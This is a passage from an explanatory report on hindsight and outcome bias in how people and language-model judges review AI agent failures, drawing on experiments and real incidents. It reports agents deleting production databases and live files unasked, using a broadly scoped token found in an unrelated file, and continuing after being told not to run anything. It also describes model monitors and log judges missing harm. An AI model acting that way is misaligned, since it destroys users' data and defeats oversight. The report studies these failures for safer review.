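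On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the models averaged 0.33, and all 20 scored above zero. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.53. The lowest score, 0.12, came from a very small Llama model that failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests.

Those models date from 2024. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of each outcome under four conditions:

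- Foresight: the model read only the situation.
- Reconstruction with an instruction: the model learned that the outcome had happened, but the prompt told it to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
- Reconstruction without the instruction: the model learned the outcome and answered the same backward-looking question.
- Post-outcome judgment: the model learned the outcome and then answered the foresight question, so the right answer was 100%.

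The table gives the average shift from the foresight estimate in percentage points. A positive number means the model rated the outcome as more likely after being told it had happened.

| Model | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
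| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, none of the models showed the usual bias on average. Most shifted slightly the other way and rated the outcome as less likely than they had in foresight. Fischhoff's students, by contrast, tried to ignore the ending but still overestimated how much they would have known without it. The models may be overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The situations also come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

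Without the instruction, three of the models raised their estimates by nearly 50 points after learning that the event had happened. They probably took the question to be whether it had happened. People can misread the question in the same way, but telling them to disregard the outcome lowered their estimates by only about ten points in the experiment described earlier.

The effect on a label would be the same whatever the cause. Suppose a company gives GPT-6.1 Sol the full log of the deleted storage volume and asks how likely it was that the volume held live data. Unless the prompt clearly tells the model to disregard the outcome, the answer may be close to 100%, which would make any deletion look reckless. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates barely shifted in either condition, so the choice of model matters as well as the prompt.

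Jhang mainly tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one helps, and found no consistent benefit. In post-outcome judgment, asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answer about 11 points further from the correct 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to ignore the outcome, asking for five estimates created a hindsight shift of about 6 points where there had been none.

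Jhang found less bias than Malberg and colleagues partly because Jhang tested newer models, but the prompt also mattered. The outcome heavily influenced half of Jhang's models until the prompt told them to ignore it. Malberg and colleagues describe no such instruction. Their task is closer to incident review in one way, because the model judges what someone else could have estimated. But neither study had models judge whether a decision was reasonable, so neither measures outcome bias.

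An average shift near zero can also hide large errors in individual cases. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two older models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore race and gender partly reduced their average favoritism toward some groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the same models gave without the information. Asking the models what they would have decided if they hadn't known moved the answers further still, more than doubling the distance. If models respond to outcome information in the same way, a model could pass Jhang's test on average and still mislabel many actions.

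Christian and Mazor's method would make this easy to check. After a model labels a log, a company can remove the ending and send the log to a fresh copy of the model, whereas a person can't be made to forget the ending and judge again. Comparing the model's two answers measures the outcome's effect on that label, while experiments on people can only estimate an average effect across a group.

### Labels attached to earlier cases

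A model reviewer may also see how people labeled similar incidents in the past, because many systems search a store of old cases and put the closest matches into the model's input. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how much the recorded decisions in such cases affect the model's decision, separately from the cases' facts. The study is about how a bad label spreads rather than about hindsight, because the "outcome" here is somebody's earlier verdict on another case, not the consequence of the action under review.

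The models decided requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under the policies of nine companies and agencies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved one request, from an Airbnb guest who wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes, in three of six attempts. Yao and colleagues then added three past cases that were near-copies of the request with weaker grounds for a refund. The model approved the new request in none of six attempts when the past cases were recorded as denied by the company, and in all six when they were recorded as approved.

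Across 65 close calls, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. This comparison may overstate the larger models' resistance, because Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek and may have been more clear-cut for other models.

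Old cases, even without their recorded decisions, still influence the models' judgments. All six Claude and GPT models approved the new request 13 to 41 percentage points less often when the unlabeled old cases had strong grounds for approval than when they had weak grounds. For example, a guest having only ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest having no water at all.

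Both effects could distort reviews of agents. If a store contains three old deletions that reviewers called unreasonable only because they ended badly, a smaller model may give a new, borderline deletion the same label. If the company removes those labels but keeps three truly reckless deletions, the new one may look careful by comparison. Yao and colleagues used near-copies of each request, which makes the label effect larger than usual. But when a search tool chose the cases from a store with no near-copies, reversing the stored decisions still moved DeepSeek's answers by about 16 points.

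### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Reviewers of a failed run usually have to say which step was the decisive mistake, and researchers usually score a model reviewer by comparing its answer with a label. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *ReplayRCA* that an earlier analysis by Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step matches 67–96% of the labels in existing test suites. A reviewer can therefore score well without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that this rule is right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs from the τ-bench benchmark.

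Labels might cluster at the end because the damage becomes visible there, which would be a form of judging by outcomes. Alternatively, short customer-service tasks might tend to go wrong at the last step, when the agent makes its one important change. Naagarajan and Streif's results favor the first explanation, at least in part. The last-step rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by rerunning the agent.

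Canale and Soulis built a test that doesn't need labels. A small "worker" model does back-office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. A program checks the final records against what they should be. When a run fails, a second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole log and learns that the run failed but not why. It names one step and proposes one replacement action. The test then proceeds as follows:

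1. The software restores the simulated company to its exact state just before the chosen step.
2. It carries out the replacement action instead of the original one.
3. The same worker continues from there by itself, five times over, and the program counts how many of the five attempts succeed.
4. The software goes back to the same step, repeats the worker's original action and lets it continue five more times. This is the placebo.

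The diagnoser's score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the workers succeeded 28% of the time. In one run, the worker sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven diagnosers rewrote the email, and each of their versions led to success in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the original, so each scored +80 points. Another diagnoser instead changed the refund issued one step earlier. All five attempts then failed, compared with three successes in five with the original refund, so this diagnosis scored −60 points. A reviewer could easily have written a convincing explanation for either change.

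Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, at +51.3 points, but Canale and Soulis found no reliable difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1, so the last step was usually a poor place to intervene in these runs.

The choice of step was also inconsistent. Two models picked the same step only 62% of the time, and when GPT-6 Luna diagnosed each failure twice, it picked the same step both times for 74% of them. A company that stores one model's answer as a label will therefore often store a step that the same model would not pick again.

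Some developers tell model reviewers to look earlier in the log. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system that reviews failed search agents, instructs its reviewer to find the earliest decisive error, the point where "the failure path becomes established", even if the agent could still have recovered afterwards. This should reduce the tendency to blame the last step, but a reviewer can identify a failure path only by knowing where it led. In the storage-volume case, the reviewer might choose the moment when the agent accepted the inventory entry, even though accepting it may have been sensible at the time.

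Replay can establish causation by showing that a different action would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't show that the original action was unreasonable. A diagnoser that has read about the lost orders can replace the deletion with a command that lists the machines using the volume. That repair would prevent the loss whether the chance that the volume held live data had been one in two or one in a million. Replay also requires an environment that the software can restore, so a company that has just lost its only copy of a database can't use it.

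### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The same benchmark also tests whether models can stop failures as they happen, by having a supervisor model follow each run step by step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let the worker proceed or substitute another action, but it can intervene only once per run. It doesn't know how the run will end, and Canale and Soulis mixed 25 runs that were going to succeed with the 62 failures. Each intervention carries a 5-point penalty.

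GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures after the fact but the weakest of the five that supervised live. On the same 62 failures, it scored 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a supervisor, a gap of 14.5 before rounding (95% interval 5 to 23). None of the three other models that took both tests showed a clear gap, and one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored slightly higher as a supervisor.

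The 14.5 points are not a clean measure of GPT-6.1 Sol's hindsight bias, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The diagnoser may change any step, while the supervisor may act only at checkpoints, just before irreversible actions. The supervisor is also penalized for interruptions and has to decide whether to use its one intervention now or save it.

Some of these differences probably matter little. In 90% of its valid diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a step where it could also have intervened live, and it scored 48.2 on those. The 14.5 points exclude the penalty for interrupting, and the penalty didn't stop the model from acting, since it intervened in all 62 failing runs. However, it timed its interventions badly. In 40% of the runs it intervened earlier than the step it named when diagnosing the failure, usually by making the worker read a document or an order. The worker then still had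 to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

The remaining difference is that the diagnoser knows the run failed and can see everything that followed. Using that knowledge to find a repair is legitimate, but it would be hindsight bias to conclude that the worker should have seen the problem just as easily. Canale and Soulis asked the model only for repairs. A direct test for this bias would ask it how reasonable the worker's action was at the time, with and without the rest of the log.

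*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports a similar comparison in medicine, where language models diagnosed patients using a few pieces of evidence. The models were right 73.5% of the time when they could choose that evidence from the complete case, with the diagnosis removed, and 33.1% of the time when they had to decide what to look for as they went along. They had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so most of the difficulty lay in knowing which facts to ask for.

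An agent deciding whether to delete a volume has a harder task than a model reviewing the agent's log afterward. The reviewer may quickly spot the decisive clue, but that is weak evidence that the agent should have found it, even if both are the same model.

### Harm and carelessness that a reviewer can't see

Hiding either the consequences of an action or the steps that led to them can cause a reviewer to make the opposite error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges. A judge with this bias overlooks faulty reasoning as long as the final result is correct. Similarly, a reviewer of agents might approve a careless action because nothing went wrong.

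*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what a model misses when it sees only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault at a time, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. If the customer was eligible anyway, the refund was correct and the reply was unchanged, so the run was a near miss.

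On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct runs they came from just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full log and told it to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

The full log didn't help every judge, and it didn't help with every fault. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. The larger model still missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had added to the agent's replies, and it told those runs from correct ones about as poorly as when it read only the request and the reply. The faults were artificial and the setting was simple, with a written procedure, so the perfect score on the other faults is unlikely to carry over to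 a messy log.

A log can also leave out the harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The log looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which a reviewer can discover only by looking up the members.

Setia and colleagues compared a judge that read the log with one that could inspect the files, accounts and other records the agent left behind. In two test environments, the log judge caught 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two judges between them caught 94%. In a third environment, the log judge caught 67% and the two between them caught 77%. The judge that inspected the records raised false alarms on 14 of the 86 harmless runs in that environment, compared with 6 for the log judge.

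In the first two environments, 27 of the log judge's 31 misses came with an explanation that the agent had permission, was following instructions or was doing routine work. Those were poor excuses in these tests, which deliberately told agents to do harmful things. In an ordinary accident, they might show that the action was reasonable, but not that nobody was harmed. If a company asks a model only whether an action was "safe", the model may judge whether it was reasonable when the company wanted to know whether it caused harm, or the reverse.

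A reviewer who judges whether an action was reasonable from the record available when the agent acted still needs to know the consequences to assess how severe an incident was, and sometimes to notice that an incident occurred.

Setia and colleagues found that a judge given both the log and the records missed more harms than one given only the records, because it looked for less evidence. In the third environment, it made about 13 tool calls per run, compared with 24 for the judge with only the records. It seems to have stopped looking once it found a plausible account of events in the log.

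## What the records of agent incidents show and leave out

Most of the experiments described so far gave reviewers either a complete story or a complete log, but people who read about a real agent incident usually learn only what the agent destroyed and what the owner, the software companies and journalists wrote about it afterward. One deletion in April 2026 is better documented than most, because the founder who lost the data and the company that hosted it both published detailed accounts.

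### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers rely on.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted.

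The agent sent Railway a single request containing the volume's ID, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. Railway stored its backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. According to Crane, all this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, the rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Then Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in, and Crane said on Sunday that Cooper got the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had copies that Crane didn't know about. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix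 that*, that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who never set up backups.

Press accounts conflict with these statements and with each other. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that three months of data were still missing after the recovery, while Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane described a matching three-month gap before Railway's recovery, so The Deep Dive's report may be out of date.

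*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a later retelling, contains a more serious error. In it, the agent uses an Amazon cloud key, deletes the database, then looks for the backups and deletes them too. Crane and Railway both describe a single request, made with a Railway token. Seeking out the backups to delete them would have been a second, much worse decision, so anyone who labeled the incident from Smith's version would be judging the agent for something it didn't do. Smith's source was the head of a company that sells protection against such accidents.

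### Four questions about PocketOS

A reviewer who labeled the deletion on Saturday would have recorded three months of lost bookings. By Monday, the same reviewer would have recorded a long outage and a weekend of manual work, even though the agent's log up to the deletion had not changed.

It is much harder to say how likely the harm was when the agent acted. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The quality of that guess depends on where the agent got the volume's ID and what it had read about the volume. For example, an ID from a list of staging volumes would support the guess better than one from an old configuration file. Crane published the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the log of the steps before them.

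The agent could have looked for more information. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which documents the request the agent used, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in a specific environment. A careful reader might suspect from this that staging and production can share a volume, but Railway doesn't explain how that affects deletions.

A reviewer can judge whether the deletion was reasonable without knowing the exact chance that it would hit production. Suppose asking Crane first would have cost $20 of his time and losing the production data would cost $100,000. Asking is then the better choice if the chance of hitting production is above one in 5,000. An agent that doesn't know how Railway's volumes relate to its environments has no grounds for believing the chance is that low. On the same page, Railway warned that the request would "permanently delete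 the volume and all its data" and gave queries for looking up a volume's details.

So the deletion was probably unreasonable, judging by what could be known beforehand. It would have been just as unreasonable if the volume had held only test data. The missing part of the log could change this judgment, for example if Crane had told the agent to clear and rebuild staging whenever something failed, or if an earlier query had listed the volume as belonging only to staging.

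A label saying that the agent broke an explicit ban on deleting data would be wrong, though this is a common criticism. The agent wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers only commands for Git, the tool that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a request to Railway. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) leaves out the word "git" and so reports a safeguard against destructive actions in general. The deletion did go against the purpose of the rule, and the agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which does seem to apply.

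The agent had no apparent way of knowing about the offsite copies. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer used the same request to delete the wrong one of two volumes. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any copy to restore from, and an employee replied that the deletion was permanent. If Railway's support staff didn't mention the offsite copies, a reviewer shouldn't judge the agent's decision more leniently because those copies turned out to exist. The ordinary backups are different because Railway disclosed that they would be deleted. Crane quotes a line that still appears in Railway's *Backups*: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

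The agent's request led to the loss, but so did several decisions by people. PocketOS would have suffered much less harm if the token had carried fewer permissions, if the company had kept a recent backup elsewhere, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Railway held deletions made through its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but it carried out API deletions immediately. It has since extended the delay to the API, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). If an agent made the same request today, the customer could undo the deletion, and probably nobody would call it catastrophic.

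Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab seems right about environments. However, the ordinary tokens he lists don't limit which operations can be performed within their scope, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

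Crane also writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That defense fairly judges the decision by what people knew at the time, and the agent should be judged the same way. The agent also assumed a limit that Railway hadn't set, but it had much more reason to check because it was about to delete something.

The people involved mostly argued about who was responsible. Crane called the accident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, and wrote that the vendors' flaws had made it "not only possible but inevitable". Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Anyone who labeled the accident just an "agent failure" would take a side in this argument without establishing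 whether the agent made a poor choice.

### A live database and 48,218 files

The likelihood of harm is easier to judge in a case from July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma cleared all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

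Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. So once the agent had entered the live database's address for the shadow database, the loss was practically certain, and a reviewer can establish that without hindsight. The reviewer still has to judge whether the agent had reason to know that the address was live. Prisma's documentation warned users not to enter the same address for both databases, so comparing the two addresses would probably have been enough. That makes the action look unreasonable, unless something in the log had wrongly identified the database as a test copy.

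In a post promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, Madden argues that such cases "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures". Antipov puts much of the blame on the developer for giving the agent unrestricted access. Both may be right about the cause, since a safer tool or narrower access would have prevented the loss, but neither point makes the agent's command reasonable.

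The September case involved files on a developer's own computer. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually links to the live files. When it cleaned up the old copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the file contents saved in the local Git repository, which the developer could have used to restore the live files.

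*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written, which didn't recognize the links. How careless the agent was depends partly on who created the links. If the agent had created them during an earlier task, it already had the information it needed. If the developer had created them, the agent would have had to inspect the folders first, which is still a small effort before deleting tens of thousands of files. The story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer up, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so outsiders can't easily find out who created the links. Commenters there mostly blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions, according to a bot that summarized the discussion.

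### Confessions written afterward

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied that it had guessed, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume, hadn't read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as proof. Mallett calls it an apology, although the text Crane published doesn't contain one.

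A reviewer with the log could check parts of this reply, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. The statement that it guessed is harder to verify because it concerns what the agent believed. Unless the agent wrote down its assumption before the deletion, it may simply have inferred a likely reason from the log afterward, as any other reader could.

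Much of the rest is judgment in hindsight. The agent could have run many checks, and its reply lists the ones that would have prevented this loss. Crane had also just lost his database when he asked his question, which may have encouraged the agent to admit fault. Jhang found that knowing the outcome can shift a model's estimates too, so a model's account of its own mistake needs the same caution as any other reviewer's.

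A company could test how much a model's confession depends on the outcome by asking it to explain the deletion from two copies of the log, one ending with the loss of the production database and the other with the loss of test data. If the model called the deletion careless only after the first ending, it would be reacting to the damage. If it gave the same criticism both times, a reviewer could take that criticism more seriously, but still wouldn't know what the model had considered before acting.

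In the other two cases, the agents reported the damage without being asked. The July agent told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted blame. The September agent told its user to stop and read its message because it had broken something. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, but these two stopped. Such reports are good evidence that harm occurred and give the owner a better chance of limiting it. The July agent's acceptance of blame doesn't establish what it knew before it ran the command.

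### What never reaches a collection

Even among harmful deletions, publicity depends on who tells the story and how. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the PocketOS deletion is now listed under *Railway API* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI incidents. antjanlaban's thread about a deletion made with the same request got one reply from Railway's staff before the company's system automatically marked it as solved. The post doesn't say whether an agent was involved. In another support thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a volume holding about 400 megabytes of production backups when asked only to analyze a connection error, and nobody replied.

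The AI Incident Database's editors rely on what others publish. The database's entry on the July case, *Incident 1676* (2026), draws on the developer's Reddit post and two websites. One website dates the accident to early August, although Antipov had reported it on July 30. The editors also group similar incidents under the first one reported. This makes the collection easier to use, but it means the number of entries isn't even a count of reported accidents.

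The records include almost no near misses or ordinary successes. If the PocketOS volume had held only unimportant test data, Crane would have had nothing to post about, and the deletion wouldn't have met the OECD's definition of an incident.

Nobody can use incident reports alone to calculate how often agents cause harm, because the reports leave out the actions that went well. Suppose a collection has 20 reports of agents wrongly deleting a database in one year. That is one reported accident for every 500 deletions if agents deleted 10,000 databases that year, but one for every 500,000 if they deleted 10 million.

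The September account describes ten tasks that went well and one that didn't. Those numbers don't give a failure rate, because the failure prompted the developer to write about the tasks. If only one task in 10,000 ended this way and a million developers each gave an agent eleven tasks, there would still be about 1,100 failures to post about, and each post could truthfully describe a handful of successes followed by a disaster.

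Collections of incident reports have the same problem with the causes of accidents. Suppose all 20 reports mention that the agent used a credential it had come across. If agents also do this in most of their successful runs, knowing about it wouldn't help anyone predict which runs will end badly. Using the credential might still be unreasonable each time, just as an action that leads to a near miss can be. All three agents described here ran on Anthropic's models, which could mean that those models are more accident-prone or only that more people use them for this kind of work.

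People who compile examples also have their own reasons for choosing them. Crane lists earlier Cursor failures, including an agent that kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and concludes that "the pattern is clear". Madden opens with three other deletions before introducing Prisma's new version. These lists show that such accidents have happened more than once, which is enough to justify precautions like delayed deletion, but they can't show how common the accidents are. A company that trained an agent on labels from such a list would also give it almost no examples of risky actions that happened to end well.

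The companies that run the tools are better placed to supply the missing cases. Railway receives every deletion request made through its API and now waits 48 hours before deleting, so it can count how many deletions customers reverse. Madden writes that since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it has refused to run its most destructive commands until a human consents, so each refusal could be logged before any harm occurs. Neither number would measure how many actions were unreasonable, because people also reverse sensible deletions when they change their minds, and an agent may have a good reason to run a command that Prisma blocks. But reviewers could judge a random sample of the recorded actions without waiting for one to end in disaster.

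## Attempts to correct reviewers or blind them to the outcome

A company can try to correct reviewers who already know how an incident ended by giving them a warning, an exercise or a reliable figure for the risk. Or it can hide the outcome from reviewers until they have judged the decision. Correction is easier because nobody has to control what reviewers see, but it relies on them undoing the influence of knowing the outcome.

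### Three remedies for one flood

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three corrections on the same story, about the farmer who spent the flood-protection budget on kitchens, so the corrections are easier to compare than if each came from a separate study.

In the first experiment, 175 people estimated the chance of a flood before learning the outcome. They then read about either a harmless season or a fatal flood, estimated the chance again, and judged the farmer. The researchers hoped people would stay close to their first estimate.

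In the second experiment, people read both possible endings before learning which one had happened, so they didn't have to think of the alternative themselves. The experiment had 321 participants, including a comparison group who read only one ending.

In the third, 169 people read one ending and then learned that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

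The table shows how much the ending still affected judgments of the farmer (Cohen's *d*). The first row comes from the original experiment, which used no remedy.

| Remedy | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating the risk first | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Reading both possible endings | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hearing the expert's figure | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

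Estimating the risk first helped least. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from their second story, about a speeding driver, this remedy had no significant effect on judgments of negligence or blame. The other two remedies significantly reduced the ending's effect on all three judgments.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best. It brought the two groups' probability estimates close together, but in both stories the outcome affected punishment less when participants read both endings. The researchers didn't test these two remedies against each other, so it's uncertain which works better.

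The expert's figure also doesn't clearly remove the bias in negligence judgments. With 169 participants, a *d* of 0.28 is compatible with any effect from zero to nearly 0.6, which is about as large as the original effect. More than half of the participants put the objective chance of a flood above 5%, although they had just read the expert's figure.

Giving reviewers an accurate probability of harm may help less with labels than with negligence ratings. In the bypass-operation replication, all participants knew the death rate, but the outcome still had a large effect on ratings of the physician's decision. Negligence, as Kneer and Skoczeń measured it, is largely a question about probability. The operation study asked how good the decision was, which is closer to what a reviewer judges when calling an agent's action unreasonable.

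An expert who supplies the figure after an accident usually knows about the damage and may overestimate the risk too. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose such experts carefully because their testimony has so much influence. For the deleted storage volume, a company could check a large random sample of inventory entries and count how many are wrong, instead of relying on anyone's impression.

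### Thinking of other outcomes

Another exercise is to have reviewers explain how things could have gone differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Those told the answer were less likely to show hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Roese and Vohs also conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

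Results in legal settings are mixed. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) describes one study in which ranking the likelihood of alternative outcomes reduced hindsight bias in mock jurors judging an auditor, and another in which thinking of alternatives made no difference to practicing state judges. Conklin also notes that most of the successful remedies made people write lists, which lawyers probably couldn't ask a jury to do. A company could easily add a question asking for such a list to its incident form.

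Asking people to list too many alternative outcomes may increase hindsight bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and a colleague reported in 2002 that people who listed ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. They suggested that people find it hard to think of ten, and take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else was likely to happen.

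There is reason to doubt this finding. Sanna left the University of Michigan after another scientist found his data statistically implausible, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) critically examines his research on how easily ideas come to mind, including another hindsight-bias paper he wrote with Schwarz. The backfire result may still be right, but it needs an independent replication. In the meantime, reviewers can list one or two alternatives on the form, about as many as Arkes and colleagues asked for.

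### Warnings

Explaining hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. Kneer and Skoczeń cite a failed attempt from 1996, and the warned students in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood trial did no better than the others. Conklin describes a study of patent cases in which an instruction to avoid hindsight also failed.

A more forceful instruction has worked at least once. In a 2002 study that Conklin reviews, mock jurors judged an auditor accused of negligence. A paragraph defining hindsight bias and saying jurors are prone to it had no effect. A longer version reduced the bias. It listed things the auditor couldn't have known, such as a deepening recession, and called it "inappropriate and unfair" to use them.

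Conklin suspected that most warnings about hindsight bias fail because they come after people have absorbed the outcome. To test an earlier warning, Conklin recruited 132 Americans online to read about either a political rally whose speaker's supporters killed two congressmen the next day, or a prank with a fake gun that gave an elderly man a heart attack. Before reading, half were told that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and were asked to try to view the facts like someone who didn't know the outcome. The warned group put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others (*p* = 0.007).

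This experiment doesn't show that timing matters, because nobody received the same warning after reading the facts. It also had no group that judged the likelihood without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the bias the warning removed. An average of 41.9% still looks very high for these two cases. Some people may have lowered their answers just because they were warned that people guess too high. A reviewer who did that for every log would be more lenient toward careless actions as well as careful ones.

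In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 first-year psychology students and 49 mental health professionals who worked with offenders to read about a young man who had killed his mother, then rate his risk of reoffending on release from 0 to 100. One group read only the case. A second group also learned that he had later committed a violent offense. A third group learned this too but was told to disregard it, because nobody could have known it at the time.

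| Average risk rating | No outcome | Outcome | Outcome with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

The instruction removed about two-thirds of the students' bias. It came after the outcome, which suggests that a warning can work even then. The professionals showed no significant bias, so the instruction had little to correct. But each group had only 13 to 22 people, and the professionals' results are compatible with a shift of up to about 20 points, nearly as large as the students'. Weber and colleagues suggest that professionals may resist the bias because peers, lawyers and judges routinely scrutinize their assessments. If so, feedback and training might help people who label agent logs, but the experiment didn't test either.

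Such an instruction would be harder to write for an agent's log. The crime and the recession had not yet happened when the psychologist or auditor made a judgment, so nobody had to debate whether they could have been known. The order database, however, was already on the storage volume when the agent deleted the volume. Telling the reviewer that the agent couldn't have known this would settle the question the reviewer is supposed to answer. The company could instead tell the reviewer to disregard the loss and to count the volume's contents only if the agent had seen them or could easily have checked.

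### From lower estimates to different verdicts

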